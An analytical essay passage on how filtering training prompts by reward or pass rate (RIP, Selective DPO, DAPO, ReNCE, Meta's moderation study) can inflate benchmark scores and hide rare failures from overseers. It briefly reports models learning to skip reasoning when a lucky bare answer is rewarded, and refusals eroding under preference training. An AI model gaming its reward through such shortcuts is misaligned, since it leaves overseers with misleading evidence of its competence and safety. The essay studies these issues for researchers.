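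Lu and colleagues used a small model and did not compare filtered with unfiltered prompts. Still, their result means that a developer can't assume refusals will survive preference training on ordinary prompts. According to GPT-4, a RIP-filtered set contains only ordinary prompts. But the unfiltered WildChat set might erode refusals even faster, for the reason given above. To find out, researchers could give the same harmful requests and harmless lookalikes to the starting model, the model trained on all 20,000 prompts and the model trained on 4,538. This would require little compute, since the training is already done. No one appears to have published such a comparison for RIP or for the other filters in this section.

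The closest evidence on filtering and safety comes from reward models. *SAFER* (2025) describes a method for finding suspect safety labels in preference data. The researchers removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs and trained small reward models on the rest. Removing a small share improved the reward models' judgment on safety, but the benefit did not keep growing as they removed more. They attributed this to the loss of "rare boundary cases" that help a reward model generalize, but did not test that explanation separately. They saw a similar pattern when they chose pairs by reward instead of by their own method. The benefit began to decline at removal rates of 10% or less, whereas RIP removes 77% of its prompts.

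### Selective DPO

RIP is based on the assumption that poor responses come from poor prompts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, that some good examples are too hard for the model and that training on them harms it. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks each pair of responses by how badly a model does on it after training on other pairs, then drops the hardest. Prompts in these datasets normally come with only one pair, so removing a pair usually removes its prompt too.

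They split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and use each to score the half it has not seen. They repeat this three times, which gives six models and three scores for every pair. The score is the validation loss:

VL = −log σ( β log [π̂(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π̂(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response marked better and y⁻ the one marked worse. π₀ is the probability the starting model gives a response, π̂ is the probability after training on the other half, β is a fixed scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The margin is everything inside the outer brackets. It is positive if training on the other pairs has moved the model toward the response marked better. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. A pair is therefore hard when training on the other pairs has moved the model toward the response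 marked worse. Gao and colleagues average each pair's three losses, keep the half of the pairs with the lowest averages, and train on those from easiest to hardest.

On UltraFeedback, this raised the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's headline gains of 9 to 16 points are based on these raw win rates, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favor longer responses. After adjusting for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

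The way the cutoff was chosen inflates these numbers somewhat. Gao and colleagues decided to keep 50% of UltraFeedback after plotting results on AlpacaEval2's 805 questions, with ArmoRM as the judge in place of GPT-4 Turbo. They also recommend using AlpacaEval2 to tune the cutoff. A developer who follows this advice picks the filter that does best on AlpacaEval2 and then reports results on the same test. At least part of the gain is real, because scores on Arena-Hard also rose, from 10.4 to 17.0 and from 15.9 to 24.1. But tuning the cutoff this way favors removing prompts whose benefits AlpacaEval2 does not measure.

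Selective DPO was a clear success on chat benchmarks, but Gao and colleagues also ran several unrelated tests, which revealed lower scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 30.4 after ordinary DPO and 14.48 after Selective DPO. They attribute the drop to the filter removing many mathematical examples, which tend to be hard, and to the model often writing the right answer conversationally instead of in the format the test requires. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.58. The other three models they tried also did worse on GSM8K with the filter, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points.

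### Are the hard examples mistakes?

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard examples are simply mislabeled, in which case removing them would lose nothing useful. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller, cleaner collection of about 7,000 pairs. Training on the reversed labels was no better, and they concluded that label errors are not the main problem.

Reversing all the hard labels is a weak test for labeling errors. If 30% of them were wrong, reversing them all would correct that 30% but make the other 70% wrong, and the model would do worse. The result therefore rules out that most of the hard labels are wrong, but many could still be. Gao and colleagues ran a more informative check, using ArmoRM to decide which labels in UltraFeedback to reverse. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval2 scores rose by only 0.3 and 0.9 points, far less than with the filter, though this check depends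 on ArmoRM recognizing errors.

Their examples suggest that the answer depends on the degree of difficulty. Around the 60% mark, where extra data begins to hurt, they found correct labels on tasks that need skill, such as adding a fifteen-digit number to an eight-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the most difficult examples, they found likely labeling mistakes. In one, the task is to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The response marked better adds a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast, while the one marked worse just punctuates the line. A single cutoff removes correctly labeled hard tasks along with the bad labels.

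The claim that the remaining hard examples exceed the model's ability is based on an experiment with three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter version, 71% for the 7-billion version and 81% for the 14-billion version. If this trend continues, a filter tuned for a small model would remove examples that would be useful to a larger one, as would happen if a developer reused last year's filtered data for a larger model.

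### The hardest quarter

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* reports a similar result with a simpler measure, the average reward of ten sampled responses. The researchers ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts this way and trained one model on the hardest quarter and others on equally large random samples of the rest. For a Tulu model with 8 billion parameters, the hardest quarter gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval2 score of 24.2, compared with 29.5 for the easier prompts. The model scored 18.1 before this training, so the hard prompts still helped, but less. Training on the easiest 30% gave 38.9, compared with 34.4 for the full set. Here too the researchers tried different shares and found that 30% scored highest on AlpacaEval2. The gain on Arena-Hard was smaller, from 38.8 to 40.1.

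The researchers also tried to use the hard prompts. They presented the prompts in order from easy to hard, sampled 20 responses instead of 5 to find a better one to imitate, and borrowed good responses from a model with 70 billion parameters. None of these methods raised the length-adjusted score meaningfully. The failure of these obvious alternatives is probably the strongest evidence that removing hard prompts can be reasonable.

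But the problem nearly disappeared with a better model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 34.3 after training on the hardest quarter and 34.8 on the easier samples. Together with the Qwen results, this suggests that dropping hard prompts mainly helps weak models, and today's leading systems are far stronger than any of these. The 70B result for RIP is evidence against this, so the matter isn't settled. RIP may still work at that size because it removes junk, which doesn't help any model.

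In the self-play study, the same prompts tended to be hard for different models. More than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter were the same for two models, where chance would give fewer than 4,000. Two reward models agreed to about the same extent. Developers who filter the same public collections by reward will therefore tend to discard many of the same prompts. Comparing one company's model with another's is a common way to spot a weakness, but it would not work well if both models had acquired that weakness from the same gap in their training prompts.

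### Evidence from other studies

Independent tests of RIP and Selective DPO are hard to find, but other researchers have studied similar filters. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public collections of preference pairs and concluded that filtering on prompt quality or reward alone is not enough. In four of the five, an independent reward model agreed with the marked preference on only 70% to 80% of the pairs, and they found that misordered pairs lower performance. Their own selection from all five collections is 30% smaller than the best of them and beats it on key benchmarks. They select pairs by prompt quality, task type and reward, while trying to keep a variety of tasks. This seems a sounder way to remove junk than a cutoff on the worst response.

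Other methods conflict in the same way as RIP and preference variance. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that earlier studies disagree over whether large or small reward gaps are better. When they assumed a reward model that is always right, they found that large gaps were consistently better, especially for smaller models. Training on only the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full set. Favoring large gaps is the reverse of RIP's rule, and when Yu and colleagues trained on the half of their prompts with the largest gaps, the model did worse than with no filter.

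The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the meaning of a large reward gap depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the model is always right, a large gap identifies a pair in which one response is clearly better. If an imperfect model scores 64 responses, its mistakes are concentrated among the highest and lowest scores. But Wibisono and colleagues found that large gaps kept their advantage when noise was added to the rewards, so this explanation is incomplete.

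*Keep the Best, Forget the REST* proposes dropping the hardest, most ambiguous pairs during DPO itself, on the ground that they can dominate training when the starting model is poorly matched to human preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on two instruction-following tests fell sharply after the researchers discarded the 90% of pairs with the smallest reward differences. They took this to mean that some harder pairs are worth keeping.

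If filtering rules that discard nearly opposite sets of prompts can all raise the AlpacaEval2 score, a higher score is poor evidence that the discarded prompts were worthless. The remaining prompts may just have been enough for that test.

### Prompts the reward model does not know

A developer may also filter prompts because training breaks without it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models in stages, starting with reinforcement learning against a reward model. During this stage, the model keeps generating new responses and is trained toward those the reward model scores highly, so errors in the reward compound. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so Wang and colleagues used only prompts from that data, which contained 82,000 preference pairs.

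They also excluded mathematics and competitive programming from this stage. Including mathematics had lowered the score on a competition mathematics test by 2%, because the reward model is bad at grading proofs and sums. Both subjects returned in later stages, where a program could check the answers, so this was a good use of filtering. Unfamiliar prompts with no checkable answer had no later stage like this. A delicate request for advice, of a kind the reward model had never seen, would be missing from this part of the training.

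Earlier filtering of the reward model's data also affects which prompts this restriction allows. That data included HelpSteer2, whose original public version left out examples on which raters strongly disagreed, and HelpSteer3, from which Wang and colleagues removed about 4,000 pairs that people had rated as equally good. Each step is defensible, but together they make prompts that people found hard to judge less likely to reach the reward model. Any prompt that never reached it is also missing from this stage of training, without anyone having to decide to exclude it and without appearing in a discard set.

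A more recent method avoids RIP's mistake about refusals. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models, describes adding a set of safety prompts and using separate instructions to score the responses for safety instead of helpfulness, so a good refusal can earn a high score. The safety prompts also have looser cutoffs than the others. The model writes four responses to each, and the prompt is kept if the best response scores above 3 out of 5 and at least one point higher than the worst.

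The filter drops a safety prompt when none of the four responses scores above 3. DPO can't use such a prompt as it stands because there is no acceptable response to train the model toward. But the model failed on these prompts in every attempt, so a safety team would want to read them first.

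## Filtering prompts by pass rate in reinforcement learning

Developers usually filter prompts by pass rate when a program can check the answers. The case for filtering is stronger here than in preference training because it follows from the arithmetic of the training method. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard method for such tasks, the model learns nothing from a zero-variance prompt, one whose rollouts all pass or all fail. Filters for these prompts range from skipping a prompt for one training step to deleting it permanently, and they differ widely in how many failures they hide.

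### Why identical rewards give no training signal

Within a prompt's group of G rollouts, GRPO gives each rollout an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

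Suppose one attempt in eight passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. The single success therefore counts seven times as much as any one failure.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the rewards don't change the model. The same happens if all eight attempts pass.

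| Attempts accepted | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none rejected |

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a prompt's update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This limit is still about two thirds as large for a prompt with one success in eight attempts as for one with four, so quite hard prompts can still be useful for training.

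A prompt with a true pass rate of p produces a zero-variance group of G rollouts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). With eight rollouts, the probability is less than 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time, but it rises quickly as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

### Skipping prompts during training

The best-known filter of this kind is dynamic sampling, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025). At each step, the training software generates 16 rollouts per prompt, sets aside prompts with 0 or 16 correct answers, and draws new prompts until it has a full batch of 512. Without dynamic sampling, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the model improves, and the updates become noisier.

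Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes the researchers added to plain GRPO. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five. AIME has only 30 problems, so eight points is about two and a half problems.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a test with eight rollouts per prompt in which dynamic sampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, so the lack of improvement probably has another cause.

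Dynamic sampling is fairly harmless for oversight because the skipped prompts stay in the pool and can come up again, but it can still change the mix of tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work on multi-task training in which the share of prompts giving no signal varied drastically from task to task. If a developer draws equally from two tasks, and 80% of the prompts for one and 20% for the other give no signal, filtering turns the even split into 20% and 80%. The earlier work corrected for this by holding the ratio between tasks fixed and giving more weight to lagging tasks, and the model's performance on its worst task improved substantially.

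The larger objection is that dynamic sampling wastes compute by generating full rollouts for prompts it then discards. In an experiment in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), DAPO used 905 GPU-hours and plain GRPO used 528. The paper's alternative trains a small text model to predict the pass rate from the wording of the question, and drops a prompt before any rollout if the prediction is below 0.2 or above 0.8. With this filter, the language model averaged 39.4 on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.8 for DAPO and 37.9 for GRPO, and training took 530 GPU-hours.

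Discarding prompts before the model attempts them is a worthwhile trade-off for mathematics, but it hides more than dynamic sampling does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded prompts would have produced both passes and failures. A prompt with a pass rate of 85% lies outside their range, yet eight attempts at it would include at least one failure 73% of the time. Because the model never attempts a discarded prompt, there are no responses to read. With dynamic sampling, the model generates responses before the prompt is discarded, so the developer could save them.

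### Fixed bands and permanent removal

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, filtered problems by pass rate before training. Their training set covered six subjects, including mathematics, programming and science. They had a weak model and a strong model each attempt every problem 16 times. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times, problems that the strong model never solved, and problems on which the weak model did better than the strong one. These rules, along with some stricter ones for mathematics and science, cut the set from about 210,000 problems to 92,000. Only 3,600 of the 31,700 science problems remained.

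They also tested the filter's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on all the mathematics problems and another on the filtered set, whose problems were mostly harder, then tested both on mathematics and other subjects.

| Test | All problems | Filtered problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
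| HumanEval (basic programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (harder questions about tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

The filter raised every mathematics score but lowered the model's basic programming score by 9.2 points, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have seen only improvement. The table understates the loss because it gives the best score each copy reached within 200 training steps, and Cheng and colleagues saw accuracy on HumanEval and HiTab collapse partway through training on the filtered problems.

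Both experiments so far leave open the possibility of restoring a prompt later, but Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, remove prompts permanently. Their method trains the model to prefer its best rollouts for a prompt over the others, and it removes a prompt as "mastered" once more than 80% of its rollouts succeed. They sample eight rollouts, so seven successes are enough, and a prompt can be removed in the same step in which the grader sees the model fail it.

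The rule can also permanently remove a prompt because of a lucky result. If the model fails a prompt 30% of the time, it will still get at least seven out of eight attempts right in 26% of checks. If its ability doesn't change, there is a 59% chance that the software will remove the prompt within three checks. An unlucky result only leaves the prompt in the pool for another check, so mistaken removals accumulate.

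The published definition counts the rollouts that tie for the highest reward in the group, whatever that reward is. If a group consists of eight equally wrong answers, they all tie, so the share is 100% and the published algorithm would count the prompt as mastered. Zhang and Stratos describe the rule elsewhere in terms of correct and incorrect rollouts, so their code may well not do this. But an average score on mathematics tests would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

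ReNCE averaged 63.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 61.8 for DAPO. Zhang and Stratos never ran it without permanent removal, so how much the removal contributed is unknown. They also tested a separate rule that sets aside, for the current training step, any prompt on which more than half the rollouts succeed. Compared with dropping only zero-variance prompts, this rule raised ReNCE's average from 58.9 to 63.0 but barely changed DAPO's, from 61.8 to 61.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a pass-rate band that worked for one training method will help another.

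### A failure that happens once in a hundred attempts

Rare failures tend to occur on easy prompts, though discussion of filtering usually concentrates on hard ones. Suppose a model that is asked how to clean a bathroom gives safe advice 99 times in 100, but once recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which gives off chlorine gas, and that the grader always catches the mistake. The chance that eight rollouts are all safe is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and in that case the model appears to have nothing left to learn from the prompt.

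What happens next depends on the filter:

| Filter | Effect on the bathroom prompt |
|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling, 8 rollouts | 92% chance of a skip at this step; the prompt can return |
| Permanent removal above 80%, 8 rollouts | 99.7% chance of removal at the first check |
| Band of 20% to 80%, 16 attempts before training | Removal almost every time; the prompt survives about once in 60,000 |

Permanent removal is more likely than eight passes out of eight because the rule allows one failure. In about 7% of checks, the model recommends chlorine gas once, the grader catches it, and the software still removes the prompt. The band is stricter because a prompt needs at least four failures in 16 attempts to stay below 80%. By design, it selects against prompts that the model rarely fails.

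GRPO is good at correcting a rare failure once it appears. One bad rollout among eight gets an advantage of −2.65, the most negative value possible in a group of that size. If the prompt stays in the pool and comes up ten times, the model makes 80 attempts, with a 55% chance of at least one bad rollout. Filtering with a fixed pass-rate band reduces that chance to nearly zero.

The argument has limits. The model may learn to give safe cleaning advice from other prompts, and a 1% failure rate on one prompt is a weak training signal even without a filter. Keeping every easy prompt would also take a lot of compute. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a hundred. Developers who want to find such failures should probably use a separate test. In that case, the training data can't also serve as the test, and a record of "mastered" prompts is not evidence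 that the model is safe on them.

There is direct evidence that models sometimes fail many of the prompts they appear to have mastered. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of problems that a small mathematics model got right on every attempt. That share fell from 35.3% with four attempts to 10.2% with 256, so the model sometimes got wrong about seven in ten of the problems it seemed to have mastered after four attempts. These failures were wrong answers to mathematics problems. Harmful responses may be far rarer, which would make them even easier to miss.

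### Why developers drop prompts the model always fails

The main defence of filtering out the hardest prompts is that many prompts with a pass rate of zero are broken. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model write its own training questions about long fictional documents, then answer them. They kept only the questions it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They inspected the questions it always failed and found that these were often defective. In some, for instance, two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact.

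Questions a model writes for itself are likely to have defects, and training on a wrong answer would be harmful. But Wan and Chen don't say how many of the failed questions were defective, so "often" could mean a fifth of them or nearly all. They discarded about 1,900 questions for one model and 3,600 for another because every answer was wrong. They also sampled fewer than four answers per question on average, so a fair number of the discarded questions may have been sound and sometimes answerable by the model.

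Cheng and colleagues used a better test for defects. They dropped a problem if the strong model failed it 16 times, whether or not the weaker model they meant to train could solve it. If the weaker model always fails a problem but the strong model sometimes solves it, the problem is probably hard rather than defective, and they keep it. If the strong model always fails it too, they suspect an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key, or a task that needs tools the model doesn't have. They don't report how many of these problems they checked. The rule will also remove some sound problems that the strong model solves only occasionally.

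Their rule of removing problems on which the weak model beats the strong one is riskier. They explain such results as the weak model having memorized a wrong answer from flawed data, and they found this often enough to act on it. But if both models have a true pass rate of 50% on a problem, the weak one will come out ahead by chance in 43% of comparisons. Overseers would also want to know if a stronger model really is worse at something than a weaker one. A reviewer could distinguish a wrong answer key from a genuine weakness by reading the problem, but the filter removes both.

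Keeping always-failed prompts can also do harm. Zhang and Stratos give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts at a prompt are wrong but seven have the right format, the rewards differ, so GRPO would calculate advantages from them. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1. The seven well-formatted wrong answers each get an advantage of 0.38, and the badly formatted one gets −2.65. The model would learn to give wrong answers in the required format. A filter that checks correctness instead of reward prevents this.

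The hard prompts that do the most harm in training may be those the model passes by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts mathematics problems by how many of eight attempts succeed and compares training on each group. Medium problems helped most, and easy and medium problems together gave better results than the full set. The researchers then trained models on one problem at a time, using ten from each group. Training on an easy or medium problem usually maintained or improved performance on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many made performance much worse, sometimes worse than before training.

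In the rollouts, rewards on the harmful problems often came from shortcuts. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning, and the checker accepted the answer because it was correct. If that were the only success in eight attempts, the bare guess would get an advantage of 2.65, and the model would learn to skip the reasoning. This is a strong argument for filtering some hard prompts, but it is also a failure that overseers would want to see.

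### Learning from hard prompts

The same study included a problem in training only if the model solved it at least once within a set number of attempts. Raising that limit from two attempts to four and then to eight added harder problems, and performance almost always improved. A low pass rate is therefore not a good reason to remove a problem, provided the rate is above zero. Including the problems that stayed unsolved improved results for some models and tests and worsened them for others.

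Whether a prompt's pass rate is above zero can depend on how many times the model attempts it. Xiong and colleagues found that the untrained mathematics model solved 26.5% of problems on a single attempt but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. They argue that the training signal is missing mostly because the model gets too few attempts, and that the prompts themselves are usable. Some of the additional successes may be lucky guesses like the bare "40", so 81.3% may overstate what the model can do. But even if half of them were luck, a filter based on a few attempts would have discarded many problems the model could learn from.

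Reinforce-Ada gives more rollouts to harder prompts. One version keeps sampling until it has enough correct responses, and another estimates each prompt's pass rate from its history and gives more attempts to prompts with low estimates. Repeated failures never reduce the estimate to zero, so the method doesn't abandon a prompt. With the same total number of rollouts, training reached a given level up to twice as fast as with GRPO. This is the best evidence in this area that filtering hard prompts is partly a choice about how to allocate compute, because the same amount of compute produced better results when more of it went to prompts that a filter would drop.

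Other methods change the weight of a success instead of the number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives hard prompts more influence. In experiments on mazes and school mathematics, the model solved a larger share of its training problems at least once than it did with GRPO, and the lead lasted throughout training. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes increasing the advantage of rare correct answers within DAPO. These methods could worsen the problem of lucky guesses, because they give more influence to the rollouts in which a shortcut is most likely to have earned the reward. They are safest when the checker examines the reasoning as well as the answer.

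A model can still learn from prompts it never solves by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes a method that does this only on prompts where all of the model's own attempts failed. The developer of a leading system may not have a stronger model that can solve those prompts, but would still know which ones were unsolved, because the method needs a list of them.

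### Meta's moderation experiment

Most of this research is about mathematics, where losing a hard problem makes the model slightly worse at mathematics. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, from Meta, is more relevant to oversight because it is about deciding which posts break a platform's rules. The Meta team had a model with 8 billion parameters judge each training example six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers were mixed. Then they trained the model with GRPO on different subsets. The F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that really break the rules with the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags.

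| Training examples | Number | F1 (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |

Training on just the 61 disagreement examples, 9% of the data, gave results as good as training on the full set, with a clearer gain on another accuracy measure, from 0.85 to 0.90. Something like this is expected with GRPO, because only prompts with mixed results are likely to produce a training signal at the start.

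The table doesn't support the team's claim that removing hard examples consistently helped. Only the comparison between all 677 examples and the 601 left after removing the hard ones isolates their effect. F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86, which is within the range of uncertainty, so removing them made no clear difference. The disagreement-only set did slightly better than the full set, but it also leaves out the easy examples, so its result can't show that the hard ones were harmful. The team suggests that hard examples introduce noisy rewards, which may be true, but the experiment gives no evidence of it.

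The counts don't add up either. The paper lists 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones, which sum to 703 instead of 677. The easy and disagreement examples should together number 627, but the table has 601. Both totals would be right if there were 540 easy examples, so the 566 is probably the only error. It would barely change the conclusions, but it leaves some doubt about which examples went into the easy-only run.

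More seriously, the paper has no results for the 76 hard examples. In a yes-or-no task, six wrong answers out of six mean that the model consistently contradicts the label. Either the label is wrong, or the model has misunderstood the rule in the same way every time. If the label is wrong, someone should correct it or remove the example. If the model has misunderstood the rule, it will make the same mistake on similar posts, leaving up content that breaks the rules or taking down content that doesn't. The hard examples are 11% of the data, and a moderation team most needs to know how the finished model behaves on them.

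According to the paper, trained expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, so a first look at the 76 examples would have taken only days. The team could then have reported how many labels were wrong and whether the model trained without the hard examples still failed on the correctly labeled ones.

Meta's omission is typical of the field. Gholipour and colleagues list the measures that papers on prompt filtering usually report, and accuracy on the skipped prompts is not among them. The listed measures are the compute saved, the fraction of prompts skipped, how quickly the model improves, and its accuracy on standard tests.

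## What data pruning and curriculum learning show about averages and rare groups

Researchers who train image classifiers have measured how well a model does on the kinds of example that a filter removed, which papers on prompt filtering usually leave out. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Every test image has a known class, so researchers can easily check the model's accuracy on each class separately. This work is the clearest evidence on whether a good average can hide failure on a rare or difficult group, though much of it is old by the field's standards and the classifiers are tiny next to today's language models.

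### Easy examples first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined a curriculum, the ordering of examples from easy to hard, as a series of weightings of the training set:

Q(z) ∝ W(z) P(z)

Here P(z) is how often example z occurs in the full training set, W(z) is its current weight (between 0 and 1), and Q(z) is how often the model sees it at this stage. As training goes on, no weight may fall and the mix of examples must become more varied. At the end every weight is 1, so a curriculum finishes with the full training set. A filter breaks this last condition because a removed example keeps a weight of 0.

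Bengio and colleagues ran one experiment in which leaving out hard examples helped and one in which it hurt. In the first, they drew points from two overlapping groups and trained a simple classifier on 50 of them. Some points lay on the wrong side of the best possible boundary, so they could only mislead the classifier. Training without these points lowered the error from 17.1% to 16.3%. The lowest achievable error was 15.9%, so the filter removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. But the filter identified the misleading points using the best possible boundary, which is unknown in practice.

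In the second experiment, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent half the training time on the easy shapes and then switched to the full range. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results, because here the hard examples were an ordinary part of the task.

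Later work found that the order of examples matters less than these results suggest. For *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, comparing easy-first, hard-first and random orders under many schedules. With a normal amount of training, no order gave a statistically significant improvement. Putting easy examples first did help when they cut training to a tenth or less, or when they scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) similarly found that a curriculum sped up learning in a simple mathematical model but barely changed the final result. For language models, Toborek, Müller and colleagues report in *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) that human intuition about which text is difficult can guide the order of pretraining.

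When 20% or 60% of the labels were scrambled, the best schedules Wu and colleagues found ignored the mislabeled examples throughout training, so in effect they were filters. Gao and colleagues similarly found in Selective DPO that excluding hard pairs mattered more than ordering them. But scrambled labels are unusually well suited to filtering because they contain nothing worth learning.

### How much data there is

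Data pruning is the technique most similar to prompt filtering. A researcher scores every example in a training set, removes some and trains on the rest. Most pruning methods keep the hardest examples and discard the easiest as redundant, while many prompt filters discard the hardest.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that whether it is better to keep easy or hard examples depends on how much data there is. They analyzed a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples are harder the closer they are to the true boundary. When data is scarce, the easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and the hard ones are more likely to mislead the classifier. When data is plentiful, the rough position is already clear, and only the hard examples improve it. They also found this reversal in a neural network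 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A developer who tunes a filter on a small sample could therefore choose the wrong rule for the full collection.

Their theory also predicts a limit on how far pruning can usefully go when the difficulty scores are inaccurate. They measured inaccuracy as the angle between the boundary used for scoring and the true one. With very large datasets, keeping less than 24% of the data brought no further gain at an angle of 10 degrees, and this limit rose to 46% at 20 degrees. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when keeping 30% of the data or less.

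These limits may not apply to models that have already learned a lot. RIP kept only 23% of its prompts and still raised benchmark scores. Sorscher and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision model, pretrained on a much larger collection, on just 10% of CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy was at least as high as with the full set.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, every pruning score the researchers tried made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so they partly rebalanced the classes. A preliminary check then found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes. The harm may therefore be avoidable when researchers know the classes and correct the imbalance.

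### A single example of a rare kind

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why rare examples can be worth keeping even when they look like mistakes. It treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. Photographs of birds, for instance, include different species seen from different angles. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain only one example of some kinds.

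When a training set has only one example of some kind, learning it is useless if that kind will hardly ever appear again. But if the kind makes up roughly one in n cases, where n is the size of the training set, learning the example helps with all the later cases of that kind. One example isn't enough to tell how common its kind is, so to do well on the rare kinds that will recur, a model also has to learn the lone examples of kinds that hardly ever will.

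Feldman calls this memorization and measures it for each example:

memorization = P(correct with the example in training) − P(correct without it)

Both probabilities are for the model's answer on that same example. A high value means the model could not have learned the answer from the rest of the training set.

He illustrates the loss of accuracy with 50,000 kinds of example, whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to learn them will have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is around 15% when there are ten equally common classes. But failing to learn any one of them adds only about a thousandth of a percentage point on average, so no ordinary test would detect the loss of one rare kind.

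Removing a lone example before training has much the same effect as failing to memorize it. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabeled examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that removing highly memorized examples increases errors on new data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

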